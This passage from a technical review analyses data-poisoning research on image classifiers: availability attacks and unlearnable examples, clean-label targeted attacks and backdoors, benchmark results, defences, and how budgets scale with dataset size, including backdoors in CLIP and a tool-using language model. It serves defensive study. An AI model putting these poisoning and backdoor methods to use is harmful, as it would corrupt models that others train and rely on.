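Fowl and colleagues also tried a class-targeted version, in which the attacker pairs each class with a different one and pushes all its images towards that class. On CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy to 7.25%, about the same as the ordinary version. On ImageNet the ordinary version lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the class-targeted version lowered it to 1.45%. The researchers suggest that the large number of classes explains this difference. The ordinary attack doesn't assign target classes, and it pushes images towards a small number of the 1,000 classes. Changes that look alike across many labels don't help the victim model tell those labels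 apart, so it doesn't learn to use them. The researchers did not test this explanation by varying the number of classes within one dataset.

An attacker can also alter all the images in only a few classes. In a face-recognition test where each person was a class, Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect. The classifier's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. In this kind of attack, the class share is 100% even if the dataset share is small.

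### Why accuracy can fall below chance

To score less than guessing would, a network has to have learned something that makes it avoid the right answer.

Suppose the attacker alters a dog image so that the attacker's own network classifies it as a cat. The image still looks like a dog to a person and keeps the label *dog*, but it contains faint patterns that networks associate with cats. A victim network trained on such images learns to associate these patterns with the label *dog*, so it classifies clean pictures of cats, which contain the same patterns, as dogs. If every class were perfectly swapped with another in this way, accuracy would be 0%.

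Three of Fowl and colleagues' measurements support this explanation:

- The victim fitted the altered training images almost perfectly (99.99%) but classified only 6.16% of the original versions of those same images correctly. It had trained successfully, on the wrong patterns.
- Victims of the class-targeted attack confused the same pairs of classes that the attacker had chosen.
- When the researchers replaced each altered image's label with the class that the attacker's network saw in it, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

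The last result doesn't offer the victim a practical defence, because finding the replacement labels requires the attacker's network, or clean data to train a similar one.

### Mixing in clean images

These attacks lose most of their effect once the victim has some clean data. Fowl and colleagues replaced part of the altered dataset with clean images and compared the result with training on the clean images alone.

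| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, with altered images | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Leaving 10% of the training images clean raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.25% to 85.34%. Training on those clean images alone gives 82.30%, so the altered images add little for the victim, as their owner intended, but also do little harm. The same 10% restores less of the lost accuracy on ImageNet, perhaps because it leaves only a little over 100 clean images per class, compared with 500 on CIFAR-10.

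A model can reach fairly high accuracy even when only 5% of its training images are clean. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 with 95% of the images altered, and the models trained on them reached accuracies of 75.6%, 82.1% and 84.2%.

An attack's effect in one kind of experiment is a poor predictor of its effect in the other. The 2022 paper that introduced the total-gradient attack tested error-minimising noise in both, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Altering every training image reduced accuracy from 94.95% to 19.93%. Adding 3% of such images to the clean dataset reduced it by only 0.19 points, compared with 5.54 points for the total-gradient attack.

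Newer papers claim attacks that still work when clean data is mixed in. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) says researchers generally believe that 20% clean data is enough to nullify these attacks, but reports that its own method remains effective. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a network's accuracy was 91.16% when trained on the clean half of a dataset and 69.68% when the other half, which had been altered, was added. This loss of more than 21 points compares with the 0.3 points Fowl and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. If the result holds up, a victim who could identify the altered images would do better to discard them.

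### Results against defences

Someone who has collected altered images can try several defences and keep the best model, so the owner of the images should look at the highest accuracy that any defence reaches. Against Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted attack on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached the highest accuracy, 83.01%. This defence alters the images afresh at every training step so that the network learns to ignore small changes. The other six defences they tried, including blurring the images and adding noise to the gradients, reached at most 24.61%. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet dropped from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training.

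*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for testing attacks on overall accuracy, and defences against them, in a common framework. Qin and colleagues concluded that existing attacks are plainly inadequate for protecting people's privacy, although earlier papers had suggested that the attacks were hard to counter. They also tested two attacks on unsupervised models, which learn from images without labels.

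Some attacks withstand defences better than others. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) describes an attack called IRP, which is based on blurring the images. The most successful defence against it on CIFAR-10 added random noise to the images and then cleaned them with a pretrained diffusion model, a kind of image generator. This defence raised accuracy to 54.78%, still far below that of a network trained on unpoisoned images.

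In most of these tests, the victim trains from scratch, which favours the attacker. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) argues that unlearnable examples are vulnerable when the victim starts from a pretrained network, as many do in practice. Researchers are still developing defences, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) presents one of the most recent.

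Researchers also disagree about whether test accuracy is the right measure. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) compared methods of making data unlearnable on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, and found that the same method behaved differently across these datasets. It concludes that accuracy doesn't directly show how unlearnable the data are, and proposes another measure based on how many of the network's weights can still learn. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

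### Comparing drops across class counts

A drop in accuracy has a natural limit that depends on the dataset. If an attack reduces a CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.95% accuracy to guessing, which scores 10%, accuracy falls by 84.95 points. On TinyImageNet, where the clean classifier scores 66.65% and guessing scores 0.5%, it falls by only 66.15 points. A 13-point drop is therefore a larger share of the possible loss on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

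One way to allow for this is to divide the drop by the distance from clean accuracy to chance:

> chance-adjusted drop = (clean accuracy − poisoned accuracy) / (clean accuracy − 1/*K*),

where *K* is the number of classes. A value of 0% means that the attack did nothing, and 100% means that the victim is no better than guessing. For gradient cancelling with 3% poisons on TinyImageNet, this gives 13.22 / (66.65 − 0.5) = 20.0%. The last column below is arithmetic from the published accuracies, not a result that the researchers report.

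| Attack and dataset | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Chance | Drop in points | Chance-adjusted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling, 3%, MNIST (convolutional) | 99.13% | 89.58% | 10% | 9.55 | 10.7% |
| Cancelling, 3%, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 81.22% | 10% | 13.73 | 16.2% |
| Cancelling, 3%, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 53.43% | 0.5% | 13.22 | 20.0% |
| All images altered, CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 6.25% | 10% | 88.31 | 104.4% |
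| All images altered, ImageNet (class-targeted) | 66.56% | 1.45% | 0.1% | 65.11 | 98.0% |

The adjustment reverses the order of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet under gradient cancelling. After adjustment, Fowl and colleagues' attack is almost as effective on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although the unadjusted accuracy drops differ by 23 points. The value above 100% means that the victim model does worse than random guessing.

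The relative increase in error rate, another reasonable measure, gives the opposite order. Gradient cancelling multiplied the error rate by 3.7 on CIFAR-10, from 5.05% to 18.78%, but by only 1.4 on TinyImageNet, from 33.35% to 46.57%. The CIFAR-10 result is worse for someone who relies on a classifier that seldom errs. The formula also assumes classes of equal size, since a classifier can beat 1/*K* on an uneven dataset by always choosing the largest class. Rescaling also can't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effects of the victim's architecture, the image size and the number of images per class, which all differ between the two tests.

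## Do published success rates hold up in a common test?

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a common test for attacks that try to make a classifier output a particular label chosen by the attacker. They first repeated four published attacks in conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time to see which results still held.

Two of the four attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, target a single test image. The other two are backdoors that leave the labels correct: the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues, and one that Turner, Tsipras and Madry proposed in 2018. Papers call the latter the "clean-label backdoor" or "label-consistent backdoor", but both names would fit many other attacks, so "Turner backdoor" is clearer. In the Turner backdoor, the attacker alters each base image so that a trained network misclassifies it, then adds the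 trigger. The image's ordinary features no longer clearly indicate its label, so the victim model learns to rely on the trigger.

### Repeating the original tests

| Attack | Poisons | Victim's network | What the victim trains | Perturbation bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | Small AlexNet | All layers, on all of CIFAR-10 | None | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | ResNet-18 | Last layer, on 500 images | 25.5/255 | 88% |
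| Turner backdoor | 500 | Narrow ResNet | Whole network from scratch, on all of CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | Modified AlexNet | Last layer, on all of CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 69% |

Each success rate in the common test comes from 100 trials with randomly drawn classes and images. The original papers mostly used a few fixed pairs of classes and fewer trials.

The high published rates are therefore reproducible. Feature collision did better than in its original paper, where 50 poisons succeeded against 53–70% of the attacked airplanes. Convex polytope also beat most of its original results, but on an easier task. Zhu and colleagues had tested it on networks the attacker had never seen, whereas here the attacker made the poisons with the victim's own network.

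In every test except the Turner backdoor's, the victim took a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and trained it further on the same images, with poisons among them. There seems to be little reason to do this in practice, since transfer learning normally adapts a network to new data.

### Changing one condition at a time

The table gives the success rate after each change. A dash means that the researchers report no result.

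| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Turner backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% | – | – |
| Augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% or 19.09% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% (as in baseline) | 80% | 18% |
| Bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Features learned from CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
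| Architecture unknown to attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (as in baseline) | 2% |
| Attacked image flipped | 7% | 40% | – | – |

**Data augmentation and optimiser.** The researchers augmented the training images with random flips and crops, which the baselines lacked, and normalised the pixel values (rescaled them to a standard range). Every attack they tested became much weaker. One likely reason is that a model can't fit the images so exactly when each one changes slightly every epoch. With augmentation and the Adam optimiser, the small AlexNet's accuracy on its own training images fell from 99.99% to 90.35%, while its accuracy on test images rose from about 74% to 82%. Flips and crops also move the Turner backdoor's trigger, which the attacker had put in one corner.

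Schwarzschild and colleagues say that networks trained with SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are significantly harder to poison than networks trained with Adam, which adapts the size of each training step separately for each weight. Their figures support this only for the convex polytope attack. The feature collision attack did slightly better against SGD than against Adam.

The main text gives a success rate of 19.09% for the convex polytope attack with augmentation and SGD, but the appendix gives 12%. The appendix figure is more credible, because 100 trials cannot produce a rate of 19.09% (21 successes in 110 trials would).

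Feature collision almost stopped working when a ResNet-18 replaced the small AlexNet as the victim, and the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded only about a quarter as often. Both AlexNets classified only 74–77% of test images correctly, compared with 87% for a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation. A better network probably separates the classes more clearly, so the attacker has to move a poison's features further to match those of an image from another class. The Turner backdoor's success rate hardly changed, perhaps because its baseline victim was already a kind of ResNet.

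The tighter bound of 8/255 rules out the large changes that feature collision depended on, including the blended copy of the attacked image. Convex polytope lost only 8 points, even though its bound shrank by more than two thirds, perhaps because no single poison has to match the attacked image. The Turner backdoor did worse because the bound also applies to its trigger, which makes the patch in the training images very faint.

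The hidden-trigger result is uncertain. The main text gives its baseline bound as 16/255, but according to an appendix note, the baseline already used 8/255 and nothing changed. The table beside that note, however, shows a fall of 10 points.

**Features learned from other data.** In the next test, the network learned its features from CIFAR-100 and the victim then trained it to classify CIFAR-10. Three attacks did worse than in their baselines. This result appears under the heading "Proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable" in the main text and "Properly Transfer Learned Models Are Vulnerable" in the appendix.

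The appendix heading is more accurate for attacks designed for transfer learning. This test used ResNet-18 networks, which had already reduced the success rate of feature collision to 4% and of the hidden-trigger backdoor to 18%. Both attacks did somewhat better than that when the network learned its features from separate data, and convex polytope succeeded every time. A network that has never learned to tell ships from frogs may place them closer together, which would make it easier to surround a frog with ships. The Turner backdoor failed because it was designed for victims that train from scratch and can learn to detect the trigger.

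**Unknown architectures.** The three attacks that rely on a network's features succeeded in at most 16% of trials when the victim used a different architecture from the attacker's. Feature matches often don't carry over to another network. The Turner backdoor's success rate was the same as its baseline because the attacker had already used a different architecture to make the baseline poisons.

An attacker who wants a car misclassified can't be sure the camera will show it exactly as the attacker's photograph does. CIFAR-10 has no second photographs of the same objects, so the researchers mirrored the target images. Feature collision then succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. Convex polytope may do better because it captures a whole region of feature space. However, the victim networks had trained without flips, and a network that has learned to treat mirror images alike might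 be easier to fool with a mirrored image.

**Trigger size.** Larger triggers made both backdoors more successful:

| Trigger size in pixels | Turner backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 86% (baseline) | 20% |
| 5 × 5 | 97% | 33% |
| 8 × 8 | 100% | 69% (baseline) |

A larger patch changes more of the network's input, so the victim can detect it more easily. The hidden-trigger backdoor looks weaker than the Turner backdoor in the baselines, and would look weaker still if both used the same size of patch. The patch's pattern also affects the success rate. When the researchers gave the Turner backdoor the hidden-trigger attack's pattern, shrunk to 3 × 3 pixels, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

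### The benchmark

The single-condition tests start from a different baseline for each attack, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. To rank them, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the conditions fixed in four tests.

| | CIFAR-10, transfer learning | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer learning | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned from | CIFAR-100 | – | First 100 classes | – |
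| Victim's training data | First 250 images of each class | All 50,000 images | Other 100 classes | All 200 classes |
| Poisons | 25 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Dataset share | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Class share | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Victims | ResNet-18, VGG11, MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18, VGG11, MobileNetV2 | VGG16, ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | VGG16 |
| Trials | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

The benchmark draws the attacked images at random from the test set and the base images from the training set, using a fixed seed so that every attack is tested on the same cases. All poisons must stay within 8/255 of their base images, and a backdoor attacker may use any 5 × 5 patch. The victim models are trained with SGD on normalised images with random flips and crops. Training lasts 40 epochs in transfer learning, where every layer but the last is frozen, and 200 epochs from scratch.

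The attacker receives one trained network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 or a VGG16 for TinyImageNet. In transfer learning, the white-box victim uses that network. The black-box score is the average over the other two architectures. The from-scratch score on CIFAR-10 is the average over all three architectures.

The researchers also tested bullseye polytope and gradient matching, but they left gradient matching out of the transfer tests because the paper that introduced it doesn't cover them.

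| Attack | CIFAR-10 white-box | CIFAR-10 black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet white-box | TinyImageNet black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
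| Turner backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

None of the four attacks from the replication keeps its baseline success rate. The Turner backdoor's rate falls from 86% to 1% when the victim model is trained from scratch, and the hidden-trigger backdoor's falls from 69% to 10% in the white-box test. Only bullseye polytope and gradient matching have success rates well above zero against victim models trained from scratch, and bullseye polytope does so only on TinyImageNet.

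Even some of the low rates may overstate what the attacks achieved. Without any poisons, the transfer victims on CIFAR-10 classify only 75–80% of test images correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would assign the attacker's randomly chosen label to 2–3% of images. The benchmark doesn't subtract this baseline, so a score of 5% may include several cases that the attacker did not cause.

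The table above follows the main text, but the appendix and the online leaderboard differ from it in places. The appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer results for every attack except bullseye polytope (for instance, 16% instead of 22% for white-box feature collision). The leaderboard, from Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, matches the main text on those results, but it gives feature collision 32% instead of 2% in the TinyImageNet black-box test and names VGG11 instead of VGG16 as the TinyImageNet victim trained from scratch.

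### Why no attack ranks first everywhere

Bullseye polytope has the highest success rate in four of the six columns. The hidden-trigger backdoor narrowly leads in the CIFAR-10 black-box test, which has two victim models per trial. It succeeded 19 times out of 200 (9.5%) and bullseye polytope succeeded 17 times (8.5%), so no attack appears to have worked well in that test.

The other exception is gradient matching's lead on CIFAR-10 from scratch, which has a clearer cause. Bullseye polytope relies on the features of an already trained network, but a victim trained from scratch learns its own features. Gradient matching influences the training steps instead.

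On TinyImageNet, however, bullseye polytope beat gradient matching even when the victim model was trained from scratch. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials and gradient matching in 8, a difference too small to show which attack is stronger. It is more surprising that bullseye polytope succeeded so often. The reason may be that its poisons made up half of a TinyImageNet class but only a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class, and a model that learns a class largely from poisons may develop features that help the attacker. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the poisons' share of the class.

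The ranking of the attacks also depends on the number of poisons. In another white-box test on CIFAR-10, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the training set at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisons from 25 to 250, which is every image in one class. Feature collision's success rate rose from 22% to 93%, while convex polytope's rose only from 33% to 49%. They describe the gains from extra poisons as almost always small, which is wrong for feature collision. The size of the training set can also change the ranking, even when poisons stay at 1% of the dataset.

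Attacks succeeded much more often in the black-box test when the attacker made the poisons using several architectures at once. With 250 poisons, the success rate rose from 17% to 69% for feature collision and from 5% to 37% for convex polytope. The low black-box scores in the main table are therefore partly due to the rule that gives the attacker a single network.

### Limits of the benchmark

Each trial requires training at least one new classifier, and Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted researchers with modest computers to be able to run the tests. They therefore used small victim models and small images, and ran only 25 trials for victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, where a single success changes the score by 4 percentage points. The victims are all convolutional networks, so the results don't show how well the attacks would work against a vision transformer.

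The single bound of 8/255 makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it also influences the outcome. Tightening the bound had lowered feature collision's success rate by 85 points and convex polytope's by only 8, so a looser bound could have ranked the two attacks differently.

The victim models also have no defence beyond ordinary data augmentation, and defences can reverse the ranking of attacks. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) tested adversarial training at a poison bound of 16/255. It reduced gradient matching's success rate from 65% to 2%, but bullseye polytope still succeeded 96% of the time.

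### Later results

Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on an early version of the benchmark in 2020. Using one network to craft the poisons, they averaged a 29.67% success rate against models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% in the 2021 paper by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The whole difference comes from MobileNetV2, where the success rate was 36% in the earlier test and 25% in the later one. Using four ResNet-18s raised the 2020 average to 33%, and using two networks of each architecture raised it to 40.67%. Nearly all the gain from mixing architectures came on VGG11, where success rose from 8% to 35%. In the mixed setup, the attacker knew all three victims' architectures, so the test was no longer black-box for any of them.

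The 40.67% result was never added to the leaderboard, which in June 2026 still listed only the original six attacks. To enter, researchers must put all 100 sets of poisons online so that others can check the result, and that extra work may have discouraged them.

Other papers use the benchmark's name or parts of its method but change the conditions. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) adapted gradient matching to backdoors by making poisons whose gradient approximates that of mislabelled images carrying the trigger. They choose base images with large gradients and retrain the attacker's network several times while making the poisons. Under the heading of benchmark results, they report an average success rate of 80.47% on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch, compared with about 4% for each of the two older backdoors.

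The bound in that comparison was 16/255, twice the benchmark's. At 8/255, *Sleeper Agent* succeeded 37.32% of the time on a ResNet-18. The attacker also seems to have used more than the one ResNet-18 the benchmark provides, because poisons made with a single ResNet-18 succeeded only about 30% of the time on the other two architectures, even at 16/255. The attack is still far stronger than the older backdoors, neither of which ever succeeded against a ResNet-18 in the benchmark's from-scratch test. But the 80% is not directly comparable with the benchmark's 26% for gradient matching.

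Most later uses of the benchmark are in papers about defences. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) cites the difficulty of comparing attacks across different set-ups and introduces a new common framework, with 20 trials per experiment. Hong and colleagues adapted the benchmark with 100 runs per attack. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) followed the benchmark in *SAGE*, with 20 trials. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results without a defence with the original ones. The results for the first three attacks come from white-box tests of transfer learning, while those for gradient matching come from tests on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

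| Test | Bound | Trials | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 8/255 | 100 | 22% | 33% | 85% | 45% |
| Han and colleagues | 8/255 | 20 | 15% | – | 100% | 75% |
| Han and colleagues | 16/255 | 20 | 25% | – | 100% | 95% |
| Hong and colleagues | 16/255 | 100 | 68.8% | 12.2% | 100% | 65% |

All three papers find that bullseye polytope is very strong when the attacker knows the victim's features, but they disagree about almost everything else. At 16/255, feature collision succeeds in a quarter of Han and colleagues' trials and in over two thirds of Hong and colleagues', although both used 500 poisons. For gradient matching, Han and colleagues report the higher success rate.

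Both later papers must have changed the benchmark's transfer test. The original uses 250 images per class, so 500 poisons would not fit into one class, and the later victims reach 93–95% accuracy instead of about 80%. The gap in gradient matching's success rates at 8/255 is harder to explain, since the architecture, the bound and the number of poisons are the same. The 30-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 trials. It may come from details of how each group made its poisons or trained its victims.

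Han and colleagues tested bullseye polytope on models trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, and it succeeded in 6 of 20 trials (30%). The original result was higher, at 11 of 25 (44%), but the two are compatible.

Both papers also report results with defenses, which the 2021 benchmark lacks. Hong and colleagues add random noise to every training image and then remove it with a pretrained diffusion model, which also removes much of the attacker's perturbation. At the weakest setting, the success rate of every white-box transfer attack at 16/255 fell to 0%, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. For models trained from scratch, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 65% to 9%, but accuracy fell by almost 6 points.

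Han and colleagues assume an expert has identified two poisons and 20 clean images. Their program removes training images that resemble the known poisons more than they resemble the known clean images. On CIFAR-10, no attack on a single image then succeeded in more than 5% of trials. On TinyImageNet, the program found only about half of the 250 poisons, but the bullseye polytope attack still succeeded less often, in 2 of 20 trials instead of 6.

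## Do more classes and more data make poisoning harder or more expensive?

Published results disagree on whether more classes and more data make poisoning harder, and comparing two datasets rarely shows why. The common image datasets differ in the number of classes, the total number of training images, the number of images per class, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean data. When all classes are the same size, adding classes also changes the total, the number of images per class, or both.

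| Change of dataset | Classes | Training images | Images per class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | × 10 | same | ÷ 10 | 93.65% to 70.97% |
| CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet | × 2 | × 2 | same | 70.97% to 57.81% |
| TinyImageNet to ImageNet-1K | × 5 | × 13 | × 2.6 | 57.81% to 66.56% |

The ImageNet accuracy comes from Fowl and colleagues, and the others come from BackdoorBench. All are for 18-layer residual networks. Clean accuracy matters because a weak classifier classifies many images with low confidence, and Shafahi and colleagues found such images easier to attack. Image size also differs between the datasets, and with the same perturbation bound, an attacker can alter 49 times as many pixels in a 224 × 224 image as in a 32 × 32 one.

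### One budget, three measures

The same attack can look very different depending on whether its poisons are reported as a count, a share of the dataset or a share of one class. The class shares below assume that all the poisons come from one class of average size.

| Test | Poisons | Dataset share | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
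| Schwarzschild and colleagues, TinyImageNet from scratch | 250 | 0.25% | 50% |
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | about 640 | 0.05% | about 50% |
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet on Cloud AutoML | about 1,280 | 0.1% | about 100% |

Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching attack succeeded 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 80% of the time on ImageNet. It used slightly more poisoned images on ImageNet, and they equaled a five times larger share of a class. As a share of the whole dataset, the ImageNet budget was only a twentieth of the CIFAR-10 budget, so this measure alone can make large datasets seem easy to poison. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.1% of the dataset equals the number of images in an average class.

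*Checkerboard* (2026), which tests a clean-label backdoor on four datasets, reports all three measures. It uses 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, 50 on CIFAR-100 and 520 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Across these datasets, the dataset share rises from 0.04% to 0.1% to 0.4%, and the class share rises from 0.4% to 10% to 40%. The researchers chose these budgets, so they don't show the minimum that each dataset requires. The fourth dataset, of celebrity faces, has eight classes of very uneven size. The attacked class contains 46,088 of the dataset's 162,770 images, so dividing the class share by eight would give the wrong dataset share.

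Changing the measure can also reverse the conclusion about which dataset is harder to poison. The table compares Schwarzschild and colleagues' white-box transfer results on CIFAR-10, for four different numbers of poisons, with their result on TinyImageNet.

| Dataset | Poisons | Dataset share | Class share | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 1% | 10% | 22% | 33% |
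| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2% | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4% | 40% | 59% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 10% | 100% | 93% | 49% |
| TinyImageNet | 250 | 0.5% | 50% | 49% | 14% |

With the same number of poisons, feature collision succeeded 49% of the time on TinyImageNet and 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, so TinyImageNet looks much harder to poison. When the poisons are measured as a share of the dataset, TinyImageNet looks easier, because half the share gave a 49% success rate there, against 22% on CIFAR-10. At similar class shares, TinyImageNet looks slightly harder. Convex polytope did worse on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at any budget tested. The victim models also had different architectures, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the dataset.

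Even when the same share of each class is poisoned, attack success can vary widely. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned a randomly chosen 10% of the images in traffic-sign classes of different sizes, and the success rate ranged from 2% to 48%.

### More images at the same percentage

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned images is enough to describe an attacker's budget. They enlarged the training set in steps from 500 CIFAR-10 images, 5 of them poisons, to the full 50,000 images with 500 poisons, keeping the poisoned share at 1%. They left each attack's other conditions as they were in its baseline test.

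| Training images | Poisons | Convex polytope | Feature collision | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Turner backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 100% | 46% | 26% | 6% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 98% | 67% | 43% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 82% | 72% | 55% | 4% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 55% | 72% | 59% | 30% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 43% | 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 26% | 78% | 53% | 92% |

When the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images and the attacker poisoned 1% of it each time, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the Turner backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Two papers that both poisoned 1% of the data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger if they used training sets of different sizes.

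The researchers don't explain the trends, but the way each victim trains suggests some reasons. The convex polytope victim retrains only its last layer. With 500 images, that layer can probably fit every one, including the poisons. With 50,000, it may misclassify some poisons, and the attack works reliably only if the victim gives every poison the adversarial label.

In the Turner backdoor attack, the victim network trains from scratch and has to learn the trigger from examples. The attack hardly ever worked with 200 poisons or fewer but improved quickly above that, perhaps because the network needed a certain number of examples. However, the number of training steps also grew. A network that trains for a fixed number of epochs takes 100 times as many steps on 50,000 images as on 500, so the test doesn't show whether the attack improved because of more poisons or more training.

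The published standard errors imply about 50 trials per success rate, or 100 for the hidden-trigger backdoor. That is enough to establish the two large trends, but not the small rises and falls. Convex polytope's baseline used the same 5 poisons and 500 images but succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 100% here. This difference is unexplained and too large to be due to chance.

Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with every attack under the conditions of their CIFAR-10 transfer benchmark. The Turner backdoor's success rate never exceeded 5%, because the victim no longer trained from scratch. Convex polytope's rose from 19% to 33% at 2,500 images, then fell to 4% at 50,000. Feature collision's varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend. The effect of dataset size therefore depends on both the attack and how the victim trains.

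### The same number of poisons in more data

An attacker who can post a fixed number of pictures online cares whether those pictures still work when the victim collects more clean data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested this with CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. They planted backdoors with a fixed number of poisoned examples and varied the size of the training set from 50,000 to 3 million images.

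With 300 poisoned samples, the backdoor was about equally strong at every dataset size, although the samples' share of the dataset fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned samples, it stayed strong up to a million images and weakened at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as the poisoned samples appear often enough.

Measuring success rates for just three poisoning levels had taken nearly 10,000 GPU hours, so here the researchers trained eight models per setting and instead measured how similarly a model represents two different images that both carry the trigger. In one backdoored model, the average similarity was about 0.1 for ordinary pairs of images and 0.78 for triggered pairs. More similar images are more likely to get the same label, but a constant similarity doesn't guarantee a constant success rate.

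Carlini and Terzis's attacks on single images succeeded less often on a larger dataset, even with the same share of images poisoned. Three poisons among 3 million images succeeded about 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis nevertheless say the larger dataset wasn't much harder to poison. The two datasets contain different pictures, so size may not be the only reason for the lower success rate.

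CLIP also differs from an ordinary classifier in having one network for images and another for text. Training moves each image's representation toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. It uses no fixed list of classes, so the poisons can't be measured as a share of a class. To use CLIP as a classifier later, someone writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and assigns each image to the class whose description has the closest representation.

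This makes one part of the attack harder. If an attacker gives an image of a dog a caption about basketball, training could move the image's representation towards basketball, as the attacker wants, or move the caption's representation towards dogs. Carlini and Terzis therefore pair the image with many different basketball captions, because it is easier for training to move one image's representation than those of all the captions. But nobody checks the captions, so the attacker can openly mislabel the poisons and doesn't need to optimise a perturbation. The result of 300 poisons in 3 million images therefore can't be used to estimate how many clean-label poisons an ImageNet classifier would withstand.

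*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model that operates software tools. Across 161 training runs, whether the model learned a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

### A minimum budget for reaching bad weights

Mathematics can show that some budgets are too small for a particular goal. Lu and colleagues derive such a minimum for attacks on overall accuracy that aim for weights chosen in advance, like their gradient-cancelling attack. Training can stop at the bad weights only if the gradients there cancel:

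> *G*(*T*) + *s* × *G*(*P*) = 0.

As before, *G*(*T*) is the average gradient over the clean images, *G*(*P*) is the average gradient over the poisons, and *s* is the number of poisons per clean image.

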